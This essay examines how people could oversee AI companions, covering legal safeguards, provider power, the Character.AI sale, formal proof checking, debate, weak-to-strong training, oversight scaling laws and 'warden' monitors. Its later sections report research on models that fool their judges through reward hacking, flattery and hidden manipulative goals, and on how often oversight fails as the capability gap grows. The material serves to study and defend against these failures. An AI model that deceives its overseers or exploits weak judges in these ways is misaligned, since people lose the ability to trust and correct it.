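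Under a duty of care, a company could take every precaution against suicide and still design its companion to keep a lonely man paying. A duty of loyalty would forbid that design if it was against his interests, but his interests are hard to determine. A trustee's duties concern property, which a court can count, whereas people disagree about how much company a man should get from a machine. A law could avoid the question, as the court did in *Keech*, by banning the conflict of interest. It might, for example, forbid companies from using conversation length to train companions.

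A licence is harder to adapt to AI. A doctor is still the same person after passing an examination, but a provider can replace the model behind a companion overnight, so a licence would have to cover one version and lapse with each major update. A written examination would also establish little, because a high score doesn't show how a model treats someone after months of daily conversation. Long supervised trials could partly replicate the years doctors spend practising under supervision.

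One advantage of liability with AI is that the transcript records everything the system wrote. But users have to realise they have been harmed before they can sue, and the company has to be able to pay. Character.AI faced claims that its products had contributed to the suicides of several teenagers. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million*. Bankruptcy normally suspends lawsuits against a company, and the people suing may have to share what is left with its other creditors.

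Of the safeguards used in unequal human relationships, second opinions carry over best to AI. Allan Brooks escaped his delusion by asking a different chatbot. However, Cheng and colleagues found that flattery is common among models, so a second chatbot may share the first one's bias. Someone close to the user, such as a sister, is a more independent adviser if the user is willing to ask her.

Reputation works badly as a safeguard with AI companions because each user sees only their own conversations, and people tend to rate flattery highly. A company can also change the model or sell the business while keeping the name people trust.

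Bans on certain kinds of intimacy would be fairly easy to enforce. The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists from having sex with current therapy clients, or with former ones for at least two years after therapy ends. The rule applies even if the client was willing and happy, so nobody has to assess the relationship. But it assumes that the psychologist has a fixed role. For *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues asked 432 US adults what they expect in seven types of relationship, such as that between a patient and a mental health provider. They sort these expectations into norms of care, hierarchy, transaction and mating. A companion app can offer one character as therapist, friend, employee and lover, which mixes all four. A rule could require products to keep the therapist and the lover apart, and an inspector could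 check this using an ordinary account.

Users of AI companions are only nominally free to leave. A client who changes accountants takes her records to the new one, but a companion's memories of its user are seldom usable in a rival product. A law could require companies to hand over those memories in a usable form, but it would do little about the user's reluctance to leave.

Shared human nature is the protection people notice least. A patient who has never met her surgeon still knows that he was once a child, that he can feel pain, and that he would probably be ashamed to harm someone through laziness. She can therefore predict some things he won't do even when nobody is watching, though she will sometimes be wrong, as the victims of romance fraud were. A language model learned from human writing and can describe shame very well, but that doesn't show that anything like shame restrains it.

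### Hinton's comparison with a mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on neural networks, has suggested building part of this shared nature into AI. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he argued that people should try to give AI systems something like maternal instincts. The only case he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. Evolution has made it hard for her to ignore the baby's crying. He expected that a superintelligent AI with such an instinct would not want to remove the instinct, because it would not want people to die. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an AI.

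If the comparison holds, it is a counterexample to premise 4, since a baby can't evaluate its mother and is usually safe with her. But grandparents, neighbours, nurses and courts protect the baby as well as the mother's instinct does, and they watch partly because some parents harm their children. Most of them can judge a mother because they know what looking after a baby involves. An AI companion alone with its user at night has nobody nearby watching it in this way.

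How an AI companion acquires its habits also affects whether it can be trusted. Neglected babies often died, so natural selection favored mothers whose care kept their babies alive, whereas preference training favors whatever behavior people approve of. It could therefore produce a system that has learned to talk like a caring mother without learning to care about results. A baby's cry is also a better guide to the baby's needs than a five-star rating is to a user's. And a company that sells subscriptions has a reason to want users to keep needing its product, while a good mother wants her child to need her less each year.

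Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, told CNN that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of his own, which is to design systems that can pursue only the goals people give them, within built-in limits that include submission to humans and empathy. Emmett Shear, a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, preferred to seek collaborative relationships between people and AI.

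Li's objection is especially strong in private life. A baby doesn't really control its mother, who decides when it sleeps and what it eats. An adult whose AI companion looked after him like a mother might be safe, but he wouldn't be overseeing it. LeCun's proposal lets people set the goals, but a flattering chatbot already gives its user what he asks for, so empathy would have to limit obedience. Somebody would then have to judge whether the system was being kind or controlling.

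### Consent and appropriate relationships

An adult, unlike a baby, can agree to a relationship, but the essay *Consent across power differentials* explains why this may not settle whether the relationship is acceptable, although many people think it does. A babysitter may know from experience what a child will notice, feel and then ask for. She can get him to want almost anything by arranging the evening, so his saying yes doesn't establish much. The same applies to any other sign of consent, because a party with enough of an advantage can influence whatever sign it looks for, even by accident and while sincerely wanting to respect the other's wishes.

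A companion app could be in the babysitter's position. Suppose it asks a user every month whether she would like to talk less. If it has learned that she is lonely on Sundays and busy on Wednesdays, its choice of day may decide her answer. *Consent across power differentials* suggests that consent has to be ongoing, so that people can change their minds when they notice something new. It also considers whether reducing the difference in power is the only real solution, and whether preferences are stable enough to be what should be respected.

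English law has a more modest solution for some human relationships. If a patient gives his doctor a gift too large for ordinary gratitude to explain, courts presume that the doctor influenced him improperly. The doctor must then show that the patient decided freely, and evidence that he had independent advice helps. The court looks at whether someone outside the relationship was involved rather than trying to read the patient's mind. This approach could work quite well for AI companions. A user who wanted to give a companion control of her savings could be required to discuss it first with someone chosen by neither the companion nor its maker. But this would be far too cumbersome for the small decisions through which most influence probably occurs.

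An appropriate relationship also requires more than consent. *Beyond Interaction* judges relationships between users and AI assistants by benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care, four values found in good human relationships. The risks it discusses include direct emotional or physical harm and fewer opportunities for personal development. *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), by Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, adds the risks that users' emotional dependence will be exploited and that users will depend materially on an assistant whose maker isn't adequately committed to their needs.

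These values can conflict. If an assistant writes every difficult message for a shy man, he consents to the help and benefits from it each time, but after two years he may be no better at difficult conversations. A good teacher would have stopped helping at some point. To do the same, an assistant would have to give him less than he asks for, and its maker would have to accept the lower ratings.

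### The provider's power to revise the relationship

An assistant that did all this would still belong to a company that could change it. In February 2023, the maker of Replika released an update that removed sexually explicit role play from the app. People who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it "cold" and "distant", and some described it as a different person. Lange calls the company's ability to do this "unilateral relationship revision power". The provider can change how a companion behaves from outside the relationship, where the user can't hold it to account.

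Lange argues that the norms of friendship and love presuppose three conditions. Each party's contributions must originate within the relationship, no outsider may control how either party behaves in it, and no outsider may replace either party while the relationship continues. Ordinary friendships meet all three. So does a child's relationship with a nanny, even though the parents set her duties and can dismiss her. If they want a nanny with a different temperament, they have to hire someone else. When a doctor retires, her patient knows that he is starting again with a new one, but the provider of an AI companion can replace the model while the name, voice and record of past conversations stay the same.

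This is why better behaviour by the AI doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a companion treats its user impeccably for a year. It does so because the provider designed it that way, and the provider can change the design tomorrow. If the companion then becomes cold, the user can reproach it, but it didn't make the decision. It may have sounded concerned about her divorce, but nobody in the conversation had committed to staying concerned, and nobody there can apologise to her. The provider might reverse the change, but Lange regards that as another product decision rather than a reconciliation.

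Telling users about the arrangement doesn't fix it. In Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, Cyrano hides under a balcony and tells Christian what to say to woo Roxane. Lange points out that even if Roxane had known, she couldn't have held Christian responsible for words that weren't his, and she wasn't talking to Cyrano.

Lange concludes that designing such companions is wrong unless weightier reasons justify it. The objection applies in a milder form to general chatbots, if their makers foresee that people will use them as companions and allow it. It doesn't apply to a companion that runs on the user's own computer and under her control.

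That exception shows that the argument isn't mainly about safety. An AI companion that runs on a home computer is protected from corporate updates, but no company can correct it if it encourages its user to stop eating. The provider usually has most of the power that effective oversight requires. OpenAI used that power badly when it made GPT-4o more flattering, then used it well by withdrawing the change. Restricting how providers use this power makes more sense than taking it away.

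Lange's remedies would restrict the provider. A provider shouldn't let a companion promise to always be there unless the provider will honor that promise. An independent body could review updates that affect established relationships, and the law could limit how companies profit from intimate disclosures. Users should get notice of changes to a companion's personality, time to opt out, and help moving their history elsewhere if the service closes. However, the opt-out could conflict with safety. If an update makes a companion less flattering, the users most attached to the flattery will probably be the ones who refuse the update.

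### The sale of Character.AI

A provider can also sell its users' private conversations. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, Fortune, 2026) reported that the bankrupt company was offering its platform along with private conversations from more than 21 million US accounts. About 2.1 million of those accounts belonged to minors, whom the company had barred from open-ended chats in 2025 (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The material included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the terms of the sale.

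The initial bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential. Hong found that the proposed agreement didn't require the buyer to keep existing privacy protections or limit what it could do with the conversations.

On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. Dent (2026) reported the deal for the technology site Engadget in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*. The company denies that this is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says the new owner will run the platform, adult users will keep their characters and chat histories, and no accounts or data belonging to under-18s will be transferred. As of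 5 December, the sale still needs approval from the bankruptcy court, which has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the attorneys general's main demands, but adults who confided in a character will soon depend on a company they didn't choose, with a backer they may not be able to identify. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, reports that one "therapist" on the platform had promised testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared would stay "just between you and me", though however well the character behaved, it could not control who would own the conversation.

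### Cheong's case against marrying a superintelligence

In *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, the legal scholar Cheong (2026) asks what would still be wrong if the AI itself were reliable. Cheong's main example is fictional. Brad, a rich and lonely novelist, pays the company Dotori five million dollars for Amer, a superintelligent companion who is safer and more emotionally capable than anything that exists now. Over 28 years, she organises his days, edits his books and helps him raise his orphaned nephew. As his memory begins to fail, Brad wants her to make his medical decisions and keep caring for the boy. Then the boy's grandparents sue for custody, and their lawyers demand everything Amer has recorded.

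Cheong thinks Brad has good reasons to want rights like those of spouses, who can make decisions for each other in hospital, inherit without a will and often refuse to testify against each other. But Cheong rejects marriage to an AI on several grounds.

Marriage joins two families, who then share holidays and help each other through illness and debt. Amer has no family to bring. Even two orphans who marry have friends and neighbours who expect them to look after each other, whereas Brad's life with Amer takes the place of such ties. Amer also can't leave. A human partner's choice to stay gives a relationship some of its value, but Amer's presence depends only on payment, which makes the bond more like a subscription. The company, Dotori, also remains involved in the relationship. It can alter Amer's personality, and it could profit from what Brad reveals in his worst hours. In-laws and friends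 might notice if something was wrong in a human marriage, but Brad has no one to do this for him in his dealings with Dotori.

Cheong assumes a reliable machine but deliberately leaves an ordinary company in control of it, so the worry about Dotori is still largely about safety. The argument about families would still apply even if Amer and Dotori both behaved perfectly and Brad died content, because marriages like his might leave society with fewer of the ties people rely on in hard times. Evidence that an AI companion is safe can't settle whether the law should treat it as a spouse, which Cheong regards as a question of social justice.

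The argument about leaving is weaker when applied to safety. Loyalty that can't end may be a defect in a lover, but people want a trustee who won't walk away. Brad's safety depends on whether he can leave Amer, and he hardly can, because the boy depends on her too.

Refusing to let Brad marry wouldn't make him safer, since he would depend on Amer just as much. Cheong therefore recommends narrower measures. Powers of attorney, advance medical directives and trusts could meet some of his needs. The law could also protect a companion's records because they are sensitive, regardless of marriage. Cheong would make companies liable for emotional harm as well. Most of these measures would also help users who have never considered marriage.

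### The dispute of November 2026 over deferring to AI

AI companies have been arguing publicly about a similar question on a larger scale, whether people should let a superintelligent system decide for them if it decides better. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios on 25 November that a consensus had formed among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relies on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. Supporters of this view argue that refusing to hand over authority becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone. They compare it to self-driving cars, which they say people should use if statistics show that they are safer.

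Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also said there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions.

Executives at Meta and OpenAI had already spoken against a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

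Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". He said he opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeated slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with this criticism. But *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report.

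In public, the leaders disagree less than the headlines suggest. None of them defends government by AI, and all sell systems that take over more and more work. Amodei appeals to legitimacy and, like Cheong, holds that a reliable system could still be the wrong one to put in charge.

Private life doesn't fit neatly on either side of Amodei's distinction. A man who asks a chatbot whether to have an operation, move house or forgive his brother hasn't appointed it to govern him. But if he has followed its advice for years, it may influence his life more than any government does, though he never decided to give it that much influence.

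The comparison with self-driving cars is also least convincing here. Engineers can count injuries per million miles, and a hospital could compare death rates when an AI makes the decisions with death rates when its doctors do. Nobody can produce such a figure for marriages that ended on a chatbot's advice, because even the couple may disagree about whether their marriage should have ended.

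## Checking the work of a stronger system

People can often check an answer they could never have found themselves. Premise 5 is that verification, interpretability and bounded deployment cannot make up for losing the ability to evaluate an AI system. Verification is the most direct reply to this premise, because a judge who can check a system's work may not need to understand the system.

Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633 may have to try 24 prime numbers before one divides it, but checking the answer, 89 and 97, takes a single multiplication. The result is the same no matter who supplied the numbers or why, so the checker doesn't have to trust the supplier.

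Checking is this easy only for someone who knows which check to make. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw AI agents writing code. When the overseers missed a hidden defect, they had usually run tests and inspected the results, but none of those checks could have exposed it. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught defects much more often on some than on others.

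### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on a single line (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge published a four-page note but no paper. The proof was about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months.

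Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. People therefore have to trust the kernel and understand the statement being proved, but they don't have to follow the steps of the proof.

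An exact formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis existed before the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added this statement to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had vetted the statement carefully, and two independent tools confirmed that it was exactly what Alpöge had proved.

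A statement can be exact and still not be the one its writer intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A careless programmer might write this for all whole numbers from zero upwards. Lean accepts that as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 came with code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code did, but a reader who saw only that it passed could easily have assumed so.

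Mathematicians also needed a checker they could trust. AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, and people found several in Lean's kernel and in similar programs. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner (*Riemann con leche*, 2026) had not seen one try this without being asked. Breitner wrote a new checker, con-leche, and formally proved that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche and several other checkers accepted the Riemann proof. They worked from an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not have affected them.

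The result didn't depend on who did the checking. Dozens of people compiled the code. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one independent checker checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the main checks at another university and found no errors.

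Mathematicians knew that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses and took other results from the Lean code. The case shows that people can check work they cannot follow, at least when they can say exactly what the work should achieve.

### Whether a companion is good for its user

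Suppose a woman has an AI companion and her sister wants to know whether it is good for her. Nobody has stated exactly what that means. The sister might try the test "She sees her friends at least as often as she wants to", which sounds reasonable and is fairly easy to check. But a woman whose companion has persuaded her that she wants no friends would also pass, since she wants to see them zero times a week and does. A mathematician can repair the faulty version of Fermat's theorem by excluding zero, but to repair this test the sister would have to separate the woman's own changes of mind from those the companion produced, which Kirk and colleagues admit is hard.

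The woman also has no checker like Lean's kernel, the program that verifies proofs. Her AI companion flatters her and keeps her company while she is judging it, and a proof can't influence the kernel that way. Strangers who read her transcripts afterwards would be more like the kernel, because the companion wouldn't be interacting with them. However, they would know very little about her life and might mistake a family joke for cruelty.

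The answer also depends on whom the question is about, unlike the answer to whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. Advice that rescues one marriage can damage another. Nobody can observe how the woman's year would have gone without the companion, and a favourable assessment of the companion may be out of date after its next update.

Narrower claims are easier to check. An inspector can test whether a companion ever says it is human, or whether it stops mentioning a former husband once the user has asked it to. Such claims are precise enough for different inspectors to reach the same verdict without understanding the model. But they cover only what the companion says, so it could satisfy all of them and still leave the user lonelier.

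### Letting two systems argue

Researchers have developed methods for questions that a judge can't settle mechanically, and they call the general problem scalable oversight. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers hope that a lie will be harder to defend than to refute.

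In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known scientific and technological developments. They ran five experiments with 507 people and also tested AI judges. About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose between two statements before and after the arguments. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but some judges heard from only one AI adviser, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it.

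| Judge | Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small model | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly improved people's answers, but more than half of the 16-point gain only brought individual judges up to the 50% they could expect from guessing. Confidence was some guide to accuracy. Only about 28% of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 after a debate, but three quarters of them were right. The results for AI judges were mixed. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the drop for Gemma was too large for that.

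A simpler version has one AI propose an answer and another criticise it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried this on programming and logic puzzles, and it helped the weaker AI judge in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Nearly all the improvement came from a single critique, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and every puzzle had an answer that a program could check.

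Developers can also use a critic during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its answers. Without a critic, the stronger model learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks impersonating the judge or another participant. When the researchers trained a critic alongside it, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

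But the critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials it won almost every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited how much it could write. Longer arguments also gave AI much of its lead over human debaters in the persuasion experiments, so a person might need the same protection as the AI judge. Kenton and colleagues warn that a judge may find it much harder to tell sound arguments from persuasive or sycophantic ones when no objective answer exists.

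### When help makes the judge less independent

Help from an AI can also make people repeat its mistakes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that an early version of GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Reading the model's arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even the wrong ones. A man who looks up his AI companion's advice may likewise become more confident in it without having tested it.

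In the newest large study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) had 416 people judge 3,957 cases, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers then showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet. Raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but on the cases Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The design can't prove that seeing Sonnet's answers caused the fall, but a different method with a different model gave a similar result.

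Suppose a woman asks a second chatbot to argue that her AI companion is bad for her. The second chatbot would help her most by pointing to something she can check, such as that she hasn't mentioned a friend by name since March. If it says the companion is making her less authentic, she can't test that, and she may believe whichever chatbot is more eloquent. It would also help her to write down her own view before reading either side, because her judgement adds most where it differs from theirs.

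### Training a strong model on weak judgement

Debate is meant to improve the judge. In weak-to-strong training, developers accept the judge's limits and train a stronger model on the judge's answers, hoping that the model will give better ones. This can work because the stronger model may already have learned the relevant distinction from other data, so the judge's answers need only roughly indicate which distinction is meant. If the judge's mistakes are random, they form no pattern for the model to copy.

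*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that student models can surpass weak teachers but still do worse than models trained on correct answers. Confident mistakes by the teacher can ruin the training when the student meets unfamiliar cases. The paper proposes using a model's internal activity to estimate which of the teacher's answers are reliable.

People who rate AI companions' replies probably don't make mistakes at random. Suppose raters compare pairs of replies, one supportive and one flattering, and choose the flattering one a quarter of the time. If these choices are scattered across conversations, the model may still learn that people generally want support, but if they occur whenever the conversation is about a quarrel, it can learn to flatter people who have quarrelled. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred chatbots that took their side in a conflict, which suggests that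 the mistakes follow a pattern.

A strong student could also behave well only where its teacher can judge it. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) summarises research on "weak-to-strong deception", in which a model meets its supervisor's expectations but misbehaves in areas the supervisor can't perceive. Mahran's theory of what evaluators can distinguish implies that no number of extra ratings from the same supervisor would reveal this misbehaviour.

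### How oversight changes as the gap grows

Most of these experiments test a few particular pairs of judge and system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how success depends on the size of the capability gap. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and an AI that tries to defeat it, and give each player an Elo score, the kind of rating that chess players have. If the overseer's score is E₁ and the opponent's is E₂, the overseer wins with probability

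p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

When the scores are equal, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and p is 1/11, or about 9%. At 800 points, p is 1/101, or about 1%. Under this formula, oversight becomes steadily less reliable as the gap widens, without suddenly failing at any point. Anyone who wants the threshold in premise 2 would have to set it by deciding how much failure is acceptable.

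These scores measure skill at one game, not general capability. Engels and colleagues expect skill to rise in a straight line with general capability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a player is too weak for small improvements to matter, like a toddler at chess. On the upper one, further intelligence brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw. If influence over a person has an upper plateau, a companion that has reached it will not become harder to resist as its general capability grows.

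Between the plateaus at low and high capability, one side's performance can improve faster than the other's as general capability rises. In a debate game, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. In a game about hidden faults in computer code, attackers gained more from general capability than overseers did. The same gap in general capability can therefore have a mild effect on oversight in one task and a severe effect in another.

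The researchers also studied nested oversight, in which people use a trusted system to oversee a slightly stronger one, then use that one to oversee the next. Every step must succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer has a 300-point advantage at the game over an opponent of equal general capability, and each point of general capability adds one point of skill for either side. An opponent with 400 more points of general capability is then 100 points ahead, and the overseer wins 36% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead at each and wins 64% of the time, so the whole chain succeeds 41% of the time (0.64 × 0.64). Four steps of 100 points reduce this to 33%, because there are more chances to fail.

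Engels and colleagues estimated how often the best chain would succeed in each of their four games at a gap of 400 points in general capability. The estimates were 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in a party game with hidden roles, 10.0% in the game about code and 9.4% in a simulated attempt to escape supervision. The debate figure is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In a shorter account, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers put success close to zero for gaps beyond about 1,000 points, though by the paper's reasoning debate should level off near 50%.

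These estimates are very rough. The researchers list general scores for their models from 1,103 to 1,377, a span of 274 points, so no two models on the list are 400 points apart. The researchers also assumed that the straight lines continue and that no player reaches the upper plateau. The scores come from a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, so a model might gain points by being agreeable. The opponents were deceptive only because the researchers told them to be.

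Later papers cite these results without repeating the games. Elasky and colleagues found that the difference between critic and judge in spotting wrong answers predicted whether the critic would help the judge, while the judge's overall ability did not. This counts against relying on one general score. For AI companions too, a general ranking of models is probably less informative about oversight than a direct test of whether people notice when a system is steering them.

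No person played as overseer in these games, and a relationship is more like many games than one. If a companion tried once a week to turn its user against her friends, and she had a 10% chance of noticing each attempt, she would have a 99.6% chance of noticing at least one within a year. This assumes the attempts are independent, but if she trusts the companion enough to explain away the first few, she will probably explain away the rest too.

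### What could serve as a standard

Lean checks a proof against a theorem, and researchers who study debate have an answer key. Verifying that an AI companion is good for its user requires a similar standard. Candidates include what the user later regrets, her well-being over several months, and the goals she set before she began. These measures fail for different reasons, so a companion that did well on all of them would deserve more confidence than one that did well on only one.

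Regret lets the user judge by her own values after she has seen some of the results, but it comes too late to prevent the harm. She also can't regret a false belief that she still holds. People sometimes regret good decisions that turn out badly and come to accept bad ones. A woman who left her husband on a chatbot's advice has a strong motive to believe that the advice was right, and the chatbot agrees with her every evening. Researchers could ask users whether they have regrets after a month away from their companions, but the most attached users would be the least likely to take part.

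Unlike users' reports of regret, a randomised trial that measures well-being can estimate how people would have fared without the companion. But it gives an average, and severe harm may be rare. If a companion seriously harmed one user in 1,000, a trial with 1,000 users would have a 37% chance of including no such case. Someone using a companion at home has no control group for comparison. Their answers to a questionnaire may also shift with their standards, and a man who believes he has found a world-changing formula may report excellent well-being for three weeks. Records of sleep or calls to friends are harder to distort, but collecting them means more surveillance of someone's private life.

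Goals set beforehand come closest to the Riemann case, where the statement existed before the proof. If a woman writes in January that she wants to see her friends four evenings a week and gives the note to her sister, the companion can't rewrite it by June. However, the goal may go out of date when she has a baby or her closest friend moves abroad. A companion trained to meet it could also nag her into four dinners a week that she doesn't enjoy. Other goals may be bad from the start, such as a dangerously low target weight.

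She must therefore be able to change her goals, which gives the companion a chance to change them for her. A waiting period and a conversation with someone else could make this less likely. This arrangement would suit a person who deliberately signs up for a companion app. Someone who started by asking a general chatbot for recipes and gradually came to confide in it would probably never have written down any goals.

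## Monitors and other third parties in a private conversation

Another party could monitor how a chatbot affects a user even if she has never set any goals for it. Allan Brooks waited three weeks before consulting a second chatbot, but a conversation monitor would read the exchange from the start. Premise 4 allows for such an overseer.

### A weaker model that warns the user

Wachowiak and colleagues tested such a monitor, which they call a warden, with 120 people. Each participant made four decisions and discussed each one with an AI: which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which business plan to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI was honest. In the other two it had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate.

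Some participants had a warden, a second AI model that monitored the conversation, and others didn't. After each of the AI's messages, the warden either stayed silent or sent the participant a short private note explaining the concern and suggesting what to do. It couldn't block or rewrite anything, or see the other model's private reasoning. The warden (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) was weaker than the model it monitored (Gemini 3 Flash).

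The AI with a hidden goal achieved it 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the business plan. It was 19 points for the hiring decision, which could be due to chance.

The warden also raised false alarms about honest AIs, and in conversations with those AIs, participants who had a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often than those who didn't. When an honest AI discussed the candidates' strengths and weaknesses, the warden too often mistook this for steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's interest in the best average return as suspicious, which reinforced some people's existing nervousness about losses. Other false alarms did little damage. For example, people warned about file access typically offered the assistant the particular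 files it needed instead of a whole folder.

Half of the conversations in the study were manipulative, which is presumably a far higher share than most people encounter. If a share q of conversations is manipulative, the warden prevents 35.0q bad decisions per 100 conversations and causes 8.6(1 − q). These are equal when q is about 0.2, so if a decision spoiled by a false warning is as bad as one spoiled by manipulation, a warden with this error rate would do more harm than good when fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative. Wachowiak and colleagues regard false alarms as the main obstacle to using wardens, and plan to build better wardens.

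They also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 kinds of decision, with a language model in place of the person. In the main comparison, wardens cut the success of hidden goals from 34.7% to 12.3%, and the success of honest AIs fell by 14.8 points. The warden's capability made surprisingly little difference:

| Warden | Hidden-goal success |
|---|---|
| None | 34.7% |
| Weak (the same model as the simulated person) | 13.5% |
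| Middling | 12.8% |
| Strong (the same model as the manipulator) | 10.8% |

In a separate comparison of weak wardens, Gemma 3 4B offered one of the two best balances between protection and false alarms. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate reduced this small model's accuracy to about the level of guessing. The explanations in the warden's notes seem to matter, because hidden goals succeeded 23 points more often when the warden could send only a fixed notice of risk. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how well one would protect a real person.

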